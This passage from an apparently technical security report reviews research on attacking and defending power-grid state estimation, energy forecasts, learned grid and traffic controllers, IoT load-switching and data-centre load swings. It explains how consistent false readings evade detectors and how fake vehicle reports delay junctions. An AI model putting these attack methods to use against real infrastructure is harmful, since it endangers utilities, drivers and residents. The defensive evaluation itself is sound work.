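2. For each important bus, calculate the smallest set of meters that could hide a false value, and note which of them share a substation or a network. When Teixeira and colleagues did this, about a third of the measurements needed only three or four altered readings, while others needed more than 20 or had complete protection.
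3. Add consistent errors of increasing size to the copied readings. Record how far the estimate moves and which alarms appear, including warnings about possible failures.
4. Let the dispatch software respond to the false estimate, then apply its decision to the true demand. Check for overloads with all equipment working and after each single failure.

The fourth step shows whether a wrong estimate would have physical consequences. It takes the most work because the test system must include the dispatch software and its real limits.

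### Why learned detectors struggle

Because the residual test misses consistent errors, many researchers have tried learned models instead. According to *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026), early designs used general-purpose neural networks, including recurrent ones, which process readings in sequence. Later designs use graph neural networks, which pass information along the lines between neighbouring buses, so they can learn which readings should change together.

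These detectors learn in two main ways. A classifier trains on examples labelled as genuine or false. The false examples generally come from simulations, so the detector may learn patterns specific to a particular simulated attack. A reconstruction detector trains only on normal data. It compresses each set of readings, rebuilds it and raises an alarm if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

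The false readings in the example city, 111, 129 and 20 MW, satisfy the flow equations as well as the genuine readings did, and the city might well produce the same values on another evening. Xiao and Weng point out that a reconstruction detector has much the same weakness as the residual test, because it also measures how far readings lie from a surface of normal values. Readings that stay on the surface cause little reconstruction error.

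A detector can do better if it uses information beyond a single scan. A sudden fall of 20 MW in one district would be suspicious if the weather and the other district's demand had hardly changed. The detector could also compare the district's estimated demand with the total from its household meters. However, an attacker who introduces the error slowly may avoid a sudden change, and household readings that arrive every 15 minutes or later cannot immediately confirm a live estimate.

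Islam and colleagues tested ten machine-learning detectors on a simulated 300-bus network, at four levels of access ranging from 10 per cent of the installed sensors to all of them. On average, their attack evaded the detectors 84 per cent of the time, although the detectors had trained on examples of it. The detectors' thresholds allowed false alarms in about 5 per cent of cases without an attack.

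The attack also caused an average load misperception of 22 per cent. This figure is the sum of the absolute errors in estimated demand at every bus, divided by the true total demand. In the three-bus example, errors of −20 and +10 MW give 30/250, or 12 per cent, although the total is wrong by only 4 per cent. In the 300-bus simulation, the absolute errors added up to about 4,100 MW, but overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, so the average error in total demand was only tens of megawatts. An operator would therefore buy nearly the right amount of power but might have a very wrong idea of where it was needed.

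The researchers did not simulate the dispatch that would follow, so it is not known whether the attack would overload anything. Chu and colleagues' findings suggest that N-1 margins would absorb much of the error, though nobody has tested this attack against them. The simulation covered one network and one year of demand, but it is good evidence that a high detection score against older attacks does not carry over to new ones. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which attacks its detector was tested against.

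### Comparing the defences

The main defences differ in whether they make false readings harder to insert, harder to design or easier to recognise.

| Defence | Mechanism | Main cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected measurements | The attacker cannot alter enough readings to keep them consistent | Securing up to one meter per unknown angle | Mathematical proof for the linear model; simulations | Fails if an intruder alters the readings after they reach the control centre |
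| Independent synchronised sensors | A separate measurement contradicts the false estimate | New sensors and a separate communication path | Follows from the same mathematics if the sensors are secure | An attacker may reach both sets of sensors |
| Small changes to line properties | The attacker's knowledge of H goes out of date | Special devices and less economical operation | Simulations | Small errors may still pass; attackers can learn the new values |
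| Physics-informed detectors | Software looks for departures from physical laws or normal meter noise | Mostly software, data and staff time | Simulations, with mixed results against new attacks | Attackers can design errors around the detector |

#### Protected measurements

Suppose the utility in the example city secures the first and third meters so that nobody can alter their readings. An undetectable change must then leave both readings unchanged. The first flow equation requires −10c2 = 0, where c2 is the shift in θ2, so c2 must be zero. The third requires 10(c2 − c3) = 0, so c3, the shift in θ3, must also be zero, and no undetectable change is possible. An attacker could still alter the second meter's reading, but the best fit would no longer absorb all of the error. A 2 MW change would probably pass as noise, but it would move the estimated flows by no more than 1.3 MW.

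Securing only the first meter would protect θ2 but leave θ3 exposed, because the attacker could alter the second and third meters together. More generally, Bi and Zhang (2013) prove in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* that, in the linear model, an angle is safe from undetectable changes if and only if the protected meters alone are enough to calculate it. Protecting a whole grid therefore takes at least as many secure meters as there are unknown angles, which can be several hundred.

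Few utilities could secure that many meters at once, and one that chooses poorly which to secure first can leave most of the grid exposed even after securing many. Bi and Zhang recommend starting with the buses where a false value would do the most harm, such as those on heavily loaded lines, and extending the protected set from there. Their approximate method found a nearly optimal set for a 300-bus network in seconds, whereas an exact calculation might take days.

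A measurement is protected only if it is secure all the way from the sensor to the estimation software. Encryption between a substation and the control centre stops someone on the network from changing a reading unnoticed. It doesn't stop an intruder who controls the remote terminal unit from changing the reading before encryption, or one who controls the SCADA master from changing it after decryption.

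#### Independent synchronised sensors

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the size and angle of a voltage directly, using a precise clock that it shares with other PMUs. If the example city installed one at bus 2, it would measure an angle of −0.12 radians, while the false readings lead to an estimate of about −0.11. If the PMU is accurate to 0.001 radians, the contradiction is obvious. That measurement alone would not protect bus 3, but a PMU that also measures the currents on both lines at bus 2 provides independent values for the first and third flows. Those flows determine both angles, so one PMU at bus 2 is enough to protect this small network.

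A larger grid needs many sensors. In the 300-bus network that Islam and colleagues used, 87 buses needed sensors so that every bus had its own or a neighbour with one.

The protection depends more on keeping PMU data independent of the ordinary readings than on the precision of the PMUs. If the two share a network or server, one intruder may be able to alter both. *Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks against PMUs* (2018) examines the conditions under which false PMU data can also go undetected. The attackers in Poland moved between sites over a shared cellular network, so a utility should check that the new sensors don't depend on one.

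#### Deliberate changes to line properties

An operator can also make the attacker's knowledge of the grid outdated, which researchers call moving target defence. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes how devices attached to selected lines change the lines' reactance, which affects how power divides between them. The operator knows the new values and updates H, but the errors the attacker adds to measurements still fit the old grid.

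Suppose the example city raises the reactance of the line between buses 2 and 3 by 10 per cent, which lowers its coefficient from 10 to about 9.1. The previously undetectable change of −10, 0 and +10 MW now leaves an inconsistency of 1 MW. With meter noise of 1 MW, this attack would trigger an alarm in about 9 per cent of scans, compared with 5 per cent for unaltered readings. An attack five times as large would trigger an alarm in about 80 per cent of scans. A small change to the line therefore exposes large attacks much better than small ones.

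Larger changes to the line make detection easier but raise generation costs, on top of the cost of the devices. An attacker with fresh measurements may also work out the new line properties. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) addresses this problem by varying the changes, and aims to balance detection against operating cost. A utility that already has such devices for managing power flows could try this defence at modest cost, but the evidence hardly justifies buying them for security alone.

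#### Physics-informed detectors

A physics-informed detector has electrical laws built into it, so it doesn't have to learn everything from examples. In *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection*, Elnour, Saleh and colleagues (2026) penalise their model during training when its predictions violate the power-flow equations. The model also uses the grid's layout, and the researchers plan the sensor positions together with the detector.

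In tests by Islam and colleagues, one older type of attack escaped an ordinary graph detector about 90 per cent of the time but a physics-informed version only 12 per cent of the time. The best physics-informed detector missed about 11 per cent of all attacks on average, but it missed the new attack 74 per cent of the time. Physical checks work well against readings that contradict each other, and the new attack was designed to avoid such contradictions.

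Li and colleagues focus on small errors and on how data is rescaled before training, a step that detector designers may overlook. Software often rescales each meter's readings by their own average and spread. The first and third flows in the example city would then no longer add up to the second, so the detector would lose a useful physical relationship. The researchers' method rescales the data in a way that preserves such relationships, then looks for changes in directions where normal readings hardly vary. In simulations on networks of 14 to 118 buses, it detected small errors better than several standard learned detectors.

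The easiest of the new ideas to adopt uses the existing residual test. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, noticed that false readings generated by neural networks can contain too little noise, because the networks learn the regular patterns in past data but not the random noise of each meter. In a grid with 100 more meters than unknowns, J should lie between about 74 and 130 in 95 per cent of scans without false data. The usual test flags only high values, so it would miss a value of 20, but a two-sided test would flag it. In simulations on 14-bus and 118-bus grids, the two-sided test caught up to 99 per cent of three kinds of generated attack, while the usual test caught at most 5 per cent.

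The two-sided test does not detect the original 2009 attack, which adds errors to genuine readings and so keeps their noise. The researchers also did not consider adaptive attackers, who could try to imitate the missing noise. The test is still worth adding because it needs no new equipment and a utility can set both thresholds from its own normal data.

For the example city, the best first step is to secure the first and third meters, because this protection doesn't depend on guessing how the attacker will design the errors. A large transmission operator would do better to start with its most heavily loaded lines, add the two-sided test everywhere, and use learned detectors as an extra source of alarms.

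## Testing energy forecasts and automated energy control

A false energy forecast misleads a grid operator about the next hours or days, whereas false measurements mislead it about the present. An attacker may be able to cause a false forecast by tampering with the weather feed, without entering the control network. In both cases, a test has to trace the error to the decision it affects.

### From an altered input to a wrong forecast

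Anyone can ruin a demand forecast by entering a temperature of 60 °C, but a simple plausibility check would reject it. Testers therefore limit how far they may move each input:

|x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

Here xᵢ is the true value, x̃ᵢ is the altered value and ε is the largest change allowed. Because temperatures and megawatts have different scales, testers often measure ε in standard deviations.

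In the example city's simple forecaster, 130 + 8 × (15 − temperature), limiting temperature errors to 0.5 °C limits the forecast error to 4 MW. A more detailed version might use three temperatures. One extra degree in the current reading would change the forecast by −12 MW, while one extra degree in either the reading from an hour ago or yesterday's would change it by +2 MW. If all three readings are 0.5 °C too warm, the errors partly cancel and the forecast falls by 4 MW. If an attacker raises the current reading by 0.5 °C and lowers the other two by the same amount, the forecast falls by 8 MW. A test that adds random errors will usually miss this worst combination.

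A neural network has too many inputs for testers to work out by hand which changes would do the most harm, so they calculate the gradient, which shows how strongly the result responds to each input. The fast gradient sign method changes every input by the maximum amount the test allows, in the direction the gradient indicates is more harmful. Testers can often find a more damaging change by taking many smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one.

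A white-box attacker, who knows the model's internals, can calculate the gradient directly, while a black-box attacker can estimate it with two queries per input value. A model that takes 72 hourly readings of four weather measurements has 288 input values, so each round of estimates needs 576 queries. Limiting queries therefore slows the black-box attack as well as attempts to copy the model.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the forecast as wrong as possible, in any direction, while a targeted attack tries to produce an error the attacker has chosen, such as forecasting a peak at 14:00 instead of 18:00.

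### Why a larger forecast error can do less harm

Suppose a factory in the example city must run for two of the next four hours, using 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) per hour. It picks the two hours with the lowest forecast prices but pays the true prices. The table shows the forecast in euros per MWh, its average error and the factory's bill.

| Forecast | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Average error | Hours chosen | True cost |
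|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 0 | 1 and 2 | €140 |
| Every price €50 too low | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 1 and 2 | €140 |
| Prices mirrored around their average | 120 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 3 and 4 | €220 |

The forecast with the largest error adds nothing to the factory's bill, because the cheapest hours still look cheapest. The mirrored forecast has a smaller error but adds €80. If the factory had ignored prices and run at half power for all four hours, it would have paid €180 in total, so the mirrored forecast is worse than having no forecast.

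### Flexible factories and false prices

Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, tested the same idea with real market data. Demand response means changing electricity use to suit conditions on the grid, in this case by running a factory harder when power is cheap. They trained a neural network with about 374,000 parameters on German day-ahead prices from 2023 and 2024, keeping November 2024 for testing. Its inputs were the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power. A scheduling program then used the network's 24 hourly price predictions to plan the factory's next day.

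The simulated attacker knew the price model completely and altered its inputs in two ways. The untargeted attack moved the predicted prices in any direction, while the targeted attack moved them towards a mirror image of the day's price curve. Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person could easily notice changes of more than 0.1 standard deviations. They based that limit on graphs of the altered data and did not test it with operators.

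Below the limit, flexible operation kept about 90 per cent of its financial advantage over running at a constant rate. The same was true of simulated versions of four real industrial processes:

| Process | Saving from flexible operation in November 2024 | Loss to the mirror attack at 0.1 | Loss at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
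| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Changes of 0.5 standard deviations would have left the aluminium plant worse off than if it had ignored prices altogether, but they produced obvious jumps in the input data.

The untargeted attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack but cost the factories much less. It tended to move the whole forecast price curve up or down, which hardly changes the cheapest schedule for a plant that has to make a fixed amount each day. The mirror attack instead changed which hours looked cheap. It worked less well in summer, when solar power gives prices a strong daily pattern that small changes to the inputs could not reverse.

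These results probably overstate what an ordinary attacker could do, since few would know the model's parameters. But the mirror attack is simple, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that an attack designed around the factory's own schedule could cause larger losses. The losses were purely financial because the false prices affected only which schedule looked cheapest. The plant's limits on power, storage and speed of change came from other sources and stayed correct.

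### Restoring power with a false demand forecast

After a blackout, a false forecast can make a restoration plan impossible to carry out, because the operator reconnects customers in stages and generation has to match demand at each stage. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated this in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, using a modified version of a standard 123-bus test network. Faults had split the network into four microgrids, which are small networks that run separately from the main grid.

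The forecasting models used 72 hours of past weather and demand. The simulated attacker altered only the few weather entries that affected the forecast most. The resulting false forecasts applied to seven grid buses. The researchers planned the restoration from those forecasts, then checked each stage against the true demand.

Three of the four microgrids failed at some stage. The attacker needed to alter only six, eight and four weather entries to make them fail, and 22, 1 and 81 per cent of their demand, respectively, went unrestored. A conventional attack on 72 entries caused only two of the three failures. The false forecasts did not change the order in which the plan reconnected customers, so an operator who checked only that order would have seen nothing unusual.

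The plan for the worst-hit microgrid was based on a second-stage demand of 2,822 kilowatts (kW), but actual demand was 2,844 kW. The gap of 22 kW, less than 1 per cent, caused a failure because most generators had fixed outputs and the few that could respond were not allowed to change theirs quickly enough. An error of 21 kW at the first stage did no harm because the limit on how quickly generators could change their output did not yet apply.

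A plan that fails over 22 kW would probably fail often without an attacker. Demand after an outage is hard to predict because heaters and fridges all start together. Chao and colleagues use a formula for this surge:

demand = normal demand × (1 + a × e^(−t/τ))

For homes reconnected in the evening, a is 0.62 and τ is 9.8 minutes. A neighbourhood that normally draws 1 MW would draw 1.62 MW at first and still about 1.22 MW after ten minutes. The study assumed that forecasts were otherwise accurate, and a real operator could respond to a shortfall by reconnecting fewer customers. The results therefore show how little spare capacity some restoration plans leave, but not how often an attack would keep people without power. The study's main remedy, which also helps with unintentional forecasting errors, is to have fixed-output generators supply more in the early stages so that flexible ones have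 room to respond later.

The factory and the microgrids reacted differently because their forecasts had different roles. The price forecast only ranked schedules that were all physically possible, whereas the demand forecast determined whether the plan was possible at all. Before running any attack, a security team can check whether an error in each forecast in the inventory would make the plan more expensive or unworkable. It should first test the forecasts whose errors would make the plan unworkable.

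### Controllers that learn by trial and error

A controller trained by reinforcement learning receives readings such as voltages and battery charge, estimates the total future reward of each possible action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. An attacker who alters the readings can give a harmful action the highest estimate without modifying the controller.

If the voltage on a street has sagged to 96% of normal but the controller receives a reading of 106%, it lowers the voltage when it should raise it. Lights then dim or equipment switches off.

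Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, simulated an automated controller that set solar inverters, batteries, voltage regulators and capacitors once an hour. It was rewarded for steady voltages, low losses and little switching. A white-box attacker, who knew the controller's internal workings, could alter each voltage reading by up to 0.1. Over about 1,200 hourly steps, the network had 650 voltage violations without an attack, 3,000 under a one-step gradient attack and 5,437 under an attack that repeated the gradient step.

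The controller's reward fell further under the one-step attack (from −7.1 to −23.3) than under the repeated attack (to −20.0), even though the repeated attack caused far more violations. Testers should therefore count violations directly, because the reward combines them with losses and wear on equipment. The allowed change was also large. Utilities commonly keep voltages within about 5 per cent of normal, so a sudden error of 10 per cent would often look suspicious. The results are weak evidence about the effects of smaller changes.

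Attackers may not need full knowledge of the controller to cause harm. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) reports that simulated attackers with limited information could easily construct harmful changes. The worst of these changes led to unworkable operating conditions, loss of equipment or large-scale disconnection of customers.

An attack on a single home would have much smaller effects. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested altered observations on a controller for one building's battery, in a simulator that uses historical demand. It concludes that harming the grid would require attacking many consumers or one very large one, such as an industrial park. The household could still end up with an empty battery or a higher bill.

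Car charging adds a deadline, because the car needs enough charge before the driver leaves. The controller in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) can also sell power from the car, but a fixed guard allows this only while there is time to recharge. In one simulated run, the charge moved between 75.7 and 85.5 per cent and met the 80 per cent target at both departures. A tester should run such a controller with and without its guard, as the researchers did, because a good result with the guard on does not show that the learned part is safe by itself. The test should also include false readings of the battery's charge, since a guard that relies on the same reading as the controller could fail with it.

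### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to altered inputs as it learns. Chung and Zhang replaced some of the controller's observations with altered ones during training, so that it learned which actions remained acceptable when the voltage readings were wrong. They began the attacks only after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes, because strong attacks at the start made learning unstable. They report that the trained controller kept voltages stable under attack in simulation.

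*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example of how adversarial training might help. Under attack, a controller without this training overloaded a line and soon caused a simulated blackout. A controller with it spread the load better and kept the network running.

Adversarial training can make ordinary forecasts less accurate. Kortmann and Cramer cite two earlier studies, one of solar forecasts and one of wind forecasts, in which it improved robustness but reduced accuracy. The simple demand forecaster illustrates why, because it can become less sensitive to a false temperature only by becoming less sensitive to temperature in general. Suppose adversarial training lowers b from 8 to 7 MW per degree, while the forecast at 7.5 °C stays at 190 MW. The forecast in MW is then 137.5 + 7 × (15 − temperature).

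| True temperature | True demand | Original forecast | Forecast after adversarial training | Original, with reading 5 °C too high | Adversarially trained, with reading 5 °C too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 °C | 190 MW | 190 MW | 190 MW | 150 MW | 155 MW |
| 0 °C | 250 MW | 250 MW | 242.5 MW | 210 MW | 207.5 MW |

On the mild evening, adversarial training reduces the attacker's effect from 40 to 35 MW. On the coldest evening, the new forecast is 7.5 MW too low without any attack, and under attack it is slightly worse than the original. A neural network can fit more patterns than a straight line, so it may lose less accuracy. Even so, a utility should compare the original and new forecasts on its most difficult days, because an average over the year could hide this loss.

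For the example city, a second weather source is a better first purchase than adversarial training. Comparing two feeds would expose a 5 °C error without making any forecast worse. Adversarial training makes more sense for a controller that must act on readings nobody can check in time, if the tester also tries attacks left out of the training.

### Switching thousands of appliances at once

An attacker can also change the demand instead of the forecast. Generation and demand have to match from second to second. If demand suddenly rises, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, 60 hertz (Hz) in North America. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

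Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) argued in *BlackIoT* that an attacker who took over enough internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters could raise demand sharply and cause blackouts. In a small model of the western North American grid, a 30 per cent rise in demand disconnected every generator. That rise would take about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of only 1 per cent caused 263 line failures and cut off 86 per cent of demand. A less damaging attack could still raise costs, since a 5 per cent rise in demand at peak time increased the cost of generation by 20 per cent.

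In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied that these simulations had left out much of the grid's automatic protection. When frequency falls below set levels, relays disconnect blocks of customers so that generators can keep running. An overloaded line also stays in service for a time that depends on the size of the overload, but the earlier model removed it immediately. Huang and colleagues included both effects in a simulation of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses.

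| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners required | Automatic response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent rise | About 822,000 | None needed | Frequency settles near 59.9 Hz |
| 10 per cent rise | More than 8 million | 5 per cent of demand disconnected | Frequency stabilises; no additional overloaded lines |
| 30 per cent rise | About 24 million | 25 per cent of demand disconnected | Frequencies in different areas drift apart, then stop diverging |
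| 30 per cent fall | About 24 million | 25 per cent of generation disconnected | Frequency returns close to 60 Hz |

None of the attacks blacked out the whole grid, although the most powerful could split it into separate islands. The Polish result surprised Huang and colleagues, because a grid that can lose its largest power station, as the N-1 rule requires, should also survive a 1 per cent rise in demand. Texas, for example, kept at least 2,700 MW in reserve, while 1 per cent of its peak demand was about 700 MW. The team concluded that the Polish model did not meet the N-1 rule.

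The protection still has victims. If relays disconnected 5 per cent of the example city's peak demand, about 5,000 homes would lose power.

One of the critics later co-wrote *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), which confirmed on a 39-bus model of the New England grid that attacks spread evenly across the network mostly fail. But attacks concentrated in a few neighbouring places, when voltages there were close to instability, succeeded much more often. Distant generators could not deliver enough power to the affected area, and relays that disconnected customers evenly across the whole grid did little to relieve a local shortage.

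Such an attacker would need a map of the grid and current information about its condition, some of which market operators publish. Choosing places at random would be unlikely to work, because only five or six of the 9,139 possible combinations of three buses gave the attacker a reasonable chance of success. Shekari and colleagues also found that changing how relays disconnect customers could lower the success rate.

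On balance, the reply's conclusion holds for attacks spread evenly across a large grid with adequate reserves. The later study gives good reason to test local attacks too, but it used a far smaller network than the reply did. Neither side has tested an attack on a real grid.

### AI data centres as a controllable load

Taking over millions of appliances is difficult, but anyone can rent computers in a data centre. Processors training an AI model together often alternate between calculating and waiting for data from each other, so their power use rises and falls in unison. This can affect a grid even without an attacker. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions sustained oscillations in the US utility Dominion Energy's network that came from a data centre.

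In the model, a facility running one large training job swings by 58 per cent of its average demand. If the example city had a 20 MW data centre of this kind, the swing would be 11.6 MW, equal to 11,600 one-kilowatt air conditioners switching on and off together. With many small, unrelated jobs, the swing is only 12 per cent because the rises and falls mostly cancel out. An attacker could stop them from cancelling out by renting many machines under false identities and synchronising their jobs.

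Two studies published in 2026 examine power fluctuations at different speeds. In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) made graphics processors vary their power use thousands of times a second and also experimented on real solar inverters. In their worst-case model of a 1-MW local grid with 90 per cent distributed energy resources, 1,000 perfectly synchronised processors distorted the current by 46.8 per cent and made the system unstable. Alexakis and colleagues reply that a data centre's own power equipment absorbs most fluctuations this fast, which limits their effect on the wider grid.

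Alexakis and colleagues instead studied slower swings, up to about five a second, which pass through that equipment. With permission, they varied the load on part of one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers once a second. The voltage in a laboratory about a kilometre away, connected to the same substation, rose and fell in time with the load, but only by 0.2 volts, less than 0.2 per cent of ordinary mains voltage. The test used a small share of the machine, which also had batteries and flywheels to smooth its demand.

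The serious effects appeared only in simulation. On a 68-bus network, large swings pushed the generators' stabilising controls to their limits, so they could no longer damp the oscillation. One generator responded roughly nine times as strongly as a simpler calculation had predicted, although the researchers had reduced its inertia to make the effect clearer. So far, the evidence from real equipment shows that rented computing can measurably disturb a nearby network, but not that it can damage one.

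Someone who only sends requests to an AI service has less control. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (2026) notes that deliberately inefficient requests keep processors busy longer and use more energy, but that hardware limits the rise in peak power.

Data-centre operators can reduce the swings by changing when jobs run. Suppose two jobs each alternate between 10 and 4 MW every half second. If they rise together, the total swings between 20 and 8 MW. If one starts half a second later, the total stays at 14 MW. Alexakis and colleagues propose slowing jobs to a common rhythm and staggering them, which loses some computing speed.

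The method also ranks jobs by how much each contributes to the facility's swings. In a simulated facility with 5,040 groups of machines, it ranked all 3,455 groups from the three large jobs above the rest. It can't distinguish an attacker from a customer with inefficient software, but staggering the jobs helps in both cases.

An ordinary 15-minute meter would record 5 MWh for the example city's data centre whether its demand was steady or swinging every second. Before connecting such a customer, the utility should therefore install a meter that takes many readings a second and agree in the contract on the largest swing it will accept.

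## Testing traffic control, cameras and other city services

A false reading at a road junction can change the lights within seconds, whereas a false energy forecast may take hours to cause harm. But a separate safety device limits which lights can be green at the same time, so tests of traffic systems mostly measure delay.

### How a junction chooses its next green light

An adaptive traffic signal continually detects road users through wire loops under the road, cameras, radar or radio messages from vehicles. Software uses these detections to estimate how many vehicles are waiting on each approach and for how long. It then picks the next stage, which is a set of compatible green lights. Before that stage starts, the controller shows a yellow light and briefly holds every light at red so that the junction can clear.

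Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting on the north–south road at one of the example city's junctions and 5 on the east–west road. A simple rule would give the longer queue the green light first. If somebody adds 10 fake vehicles to the east–west count, that road appears to have 15 and gets the green light instead. A learned controller uses more information than this rule, but it also depends on these counts.

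Many roadside cabinets also contain a conflict monitor, a separate unit that measures the voltage on the lamp circuits. It holds a fixed list of the movements that may have a green light together. If any other combination of green lights lasts more than a fraction of a second, the monitor overrides the controller and sets the lights flashing. It uses no traffic data, so false reports of queues can't affect it.

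| Harm | Does a conflict monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Crash caused by two conflicting green lights | Yes, if its list of permitted combinations is right |
| Crash caused by a missing or very short yellow light | Often, depending on the unit and its settings |
| Too little time for pedestrians to cross | Usually not |
| Long queues | No |
| An ambulance stuck in a queue | No |

An attacker can also cause delay by tripping the monitor on purpose, since a junction with flashing lights handles much less traffic.

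Software alone is a poor substitute for traffic signal hardware. *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) found 17 flaws in three open-source controllers. Developers had tried two of the controllers at real junctions. None of the flaws involved a learned model. An attacker could exploit four of them with only a network connection and no password, and seven appeared without an attacker, in ordinary operation or after a fault.

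One controller changed stage 17 times in its first eight seconds and showed conflicting green lights. When the testers restarted it during a green light, the signal turned red without showing yellow. Another controller accepted a pedestrian clearance time of zero, which cut the crossing time from ten seconds to five. Steady traffic on one road could also keep a conflicting movement waiting for ten minutes.

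Gao and Liu ran the software without a cabinet or a conflict monitor, so their results don't show what drivers would have seen. A monitor would probably have prevented the conflicting green lights, but not the short crossing time or the ten-minute wait.

A traffic signal's conflict monitor can miss a conflict if an engineer copies its list of conflicting movements from the controller's settings. In one case, those settings omitted three pairs of movements whose paths cross, and the software gave them green lights at the same time. A monitor with a list copied from those settings would have allowed this. An assessor should therefore check the monitor's list against a drawing of the junction.

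### One false vehicle at a connected junction

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, tested whether one parked car could disrupt a junction by reporting a false position and speed. They targeted a US government-sponsored system that receives such reports by radio from passing vehicles. In field tests in Arizona and California, the system had cut total delay by 26.6 per cent. It uses fixed equations, not a learned model, to calculate the signal plan with the least expected delay.

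The simulated attacker used a genuine vehicle with valid credentials, so checking the sender's identity would not have stopped the attack. The researchers took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic and tried every false arrival the car could report in each. With the system's default settings, the most harmful report raised total delay in 99.9 per cent of snapshots, by 68.1 per cent on average. If the delay without the system is 100, the system lowers it to 73.4 and the attack raises it to 73.4 × 1.681 = 123.4, which is worse than having no system.

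The weakness came from a slow roadside computer. It had to finish each plan within the shortest permitted green light, typically five to seven seconds, so the developers let it plan only far enough ahead to serve each movement once. A car that claimed it would arrive late had to fit into that single turn, so the light stayed green for it while everyone else waited. When the researchers let the program plan further ahead, the average increase in delay fell to 11.5 per cent. A tester should therefore examine the settings used at the roadside, which may differ from those in the design documents.

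A second problem remained even when the system planned further ahead. Until nearly all vehicles carry radios, which Chen and colleagues expected to take 25 to 30 years, the system has to guess where the vehicles without radios are. If one car reports that it has stopped far from the junction, the program assumes that a queue fills the lane up to that point, with one vehicle every 6.56 metres. A false report from 260 metres away can therefore make the program count about 40 nonexistent vehicles.

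Chen and colleagues simulated an hour of this attack at a real junction, using traffic they had counted from video. With half of all vehicles carrying radios and the longer planning horizon, total delay almost tripled, rising by 193.3 per cent. With the shorter horizon, the most effective attack against it raised delay by 64.2 per cent. The longer horizon let the program postpone the same drivers repeatedly, until queues of left-turning cars spilled into the other lanes. In one run, about 22 per cent of drivers who arrived on one approach during the jam took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

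No real driver was delayed. Hardware limits kept each green light between its minimum and maximum length, but the attack did not need overlong or conflicting green lights. Chen and colleagues suggested checking vehicle messages against the detectors that many junctions already have under the stop line. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, explores such a check, which combines roadside sensors with rules that real traffic obeys.

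### Fake queues and learned controllers

Learned controllers have a similar weakness. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, trained a controller by reinforcement learning on a simulated junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller chose one of eight stages based on the queue and the longest wait in each of eight lanes. The attacker could only add vehicles to the reported queues on one approach.

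Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds. It rose to 15.4 seconds with up to ten fake vehicles per lane and to 27.2 seconds with up to 20. The attacker had trained a rough copy of the controller to plan these false reports. Keeping the model secret would give little protection, however, because always reporting the longest queue allowed, which requires no copy, raised the wait to 28.4 seconds. Adding fake vehicles at random raised it to 16.2 seconds.

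Waits also differed between approaches, which the average does not show. With ten fake vehicles per lane, the wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. A driver could use such an attack to get through the junction faster. The controller in these tests was among the more vulnerable ones. Across five others trained the same way, ten fake vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds.

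Even under the strongest realistic attack, this controller did better than fixed timing, which gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *MDRC*, which simulated networks of junctions based on real traffic from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. They corrupted the controllers' data with random noise or with errors chosen to cause bad decisions. They also tested a recovery program that rebuilds a plausible picture of the traffic from the corrupted data and recent history.

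The table gives the Cologne result and the results for one learned controller on one traffic dataset from each Chinese city. The ranges cover eight attacks.

| Simulation | Measure | Fixed timing | Learned controller under attack | With recovery program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, 1 junction | Average wait | 39 s | 27 s | Not tested |
| Jinan, 12 junctions | Average travel time | 428 s | 317–521 s | 282–330 s |
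| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | Average travel time | 407 s | 442–568 s | 339–370 s |

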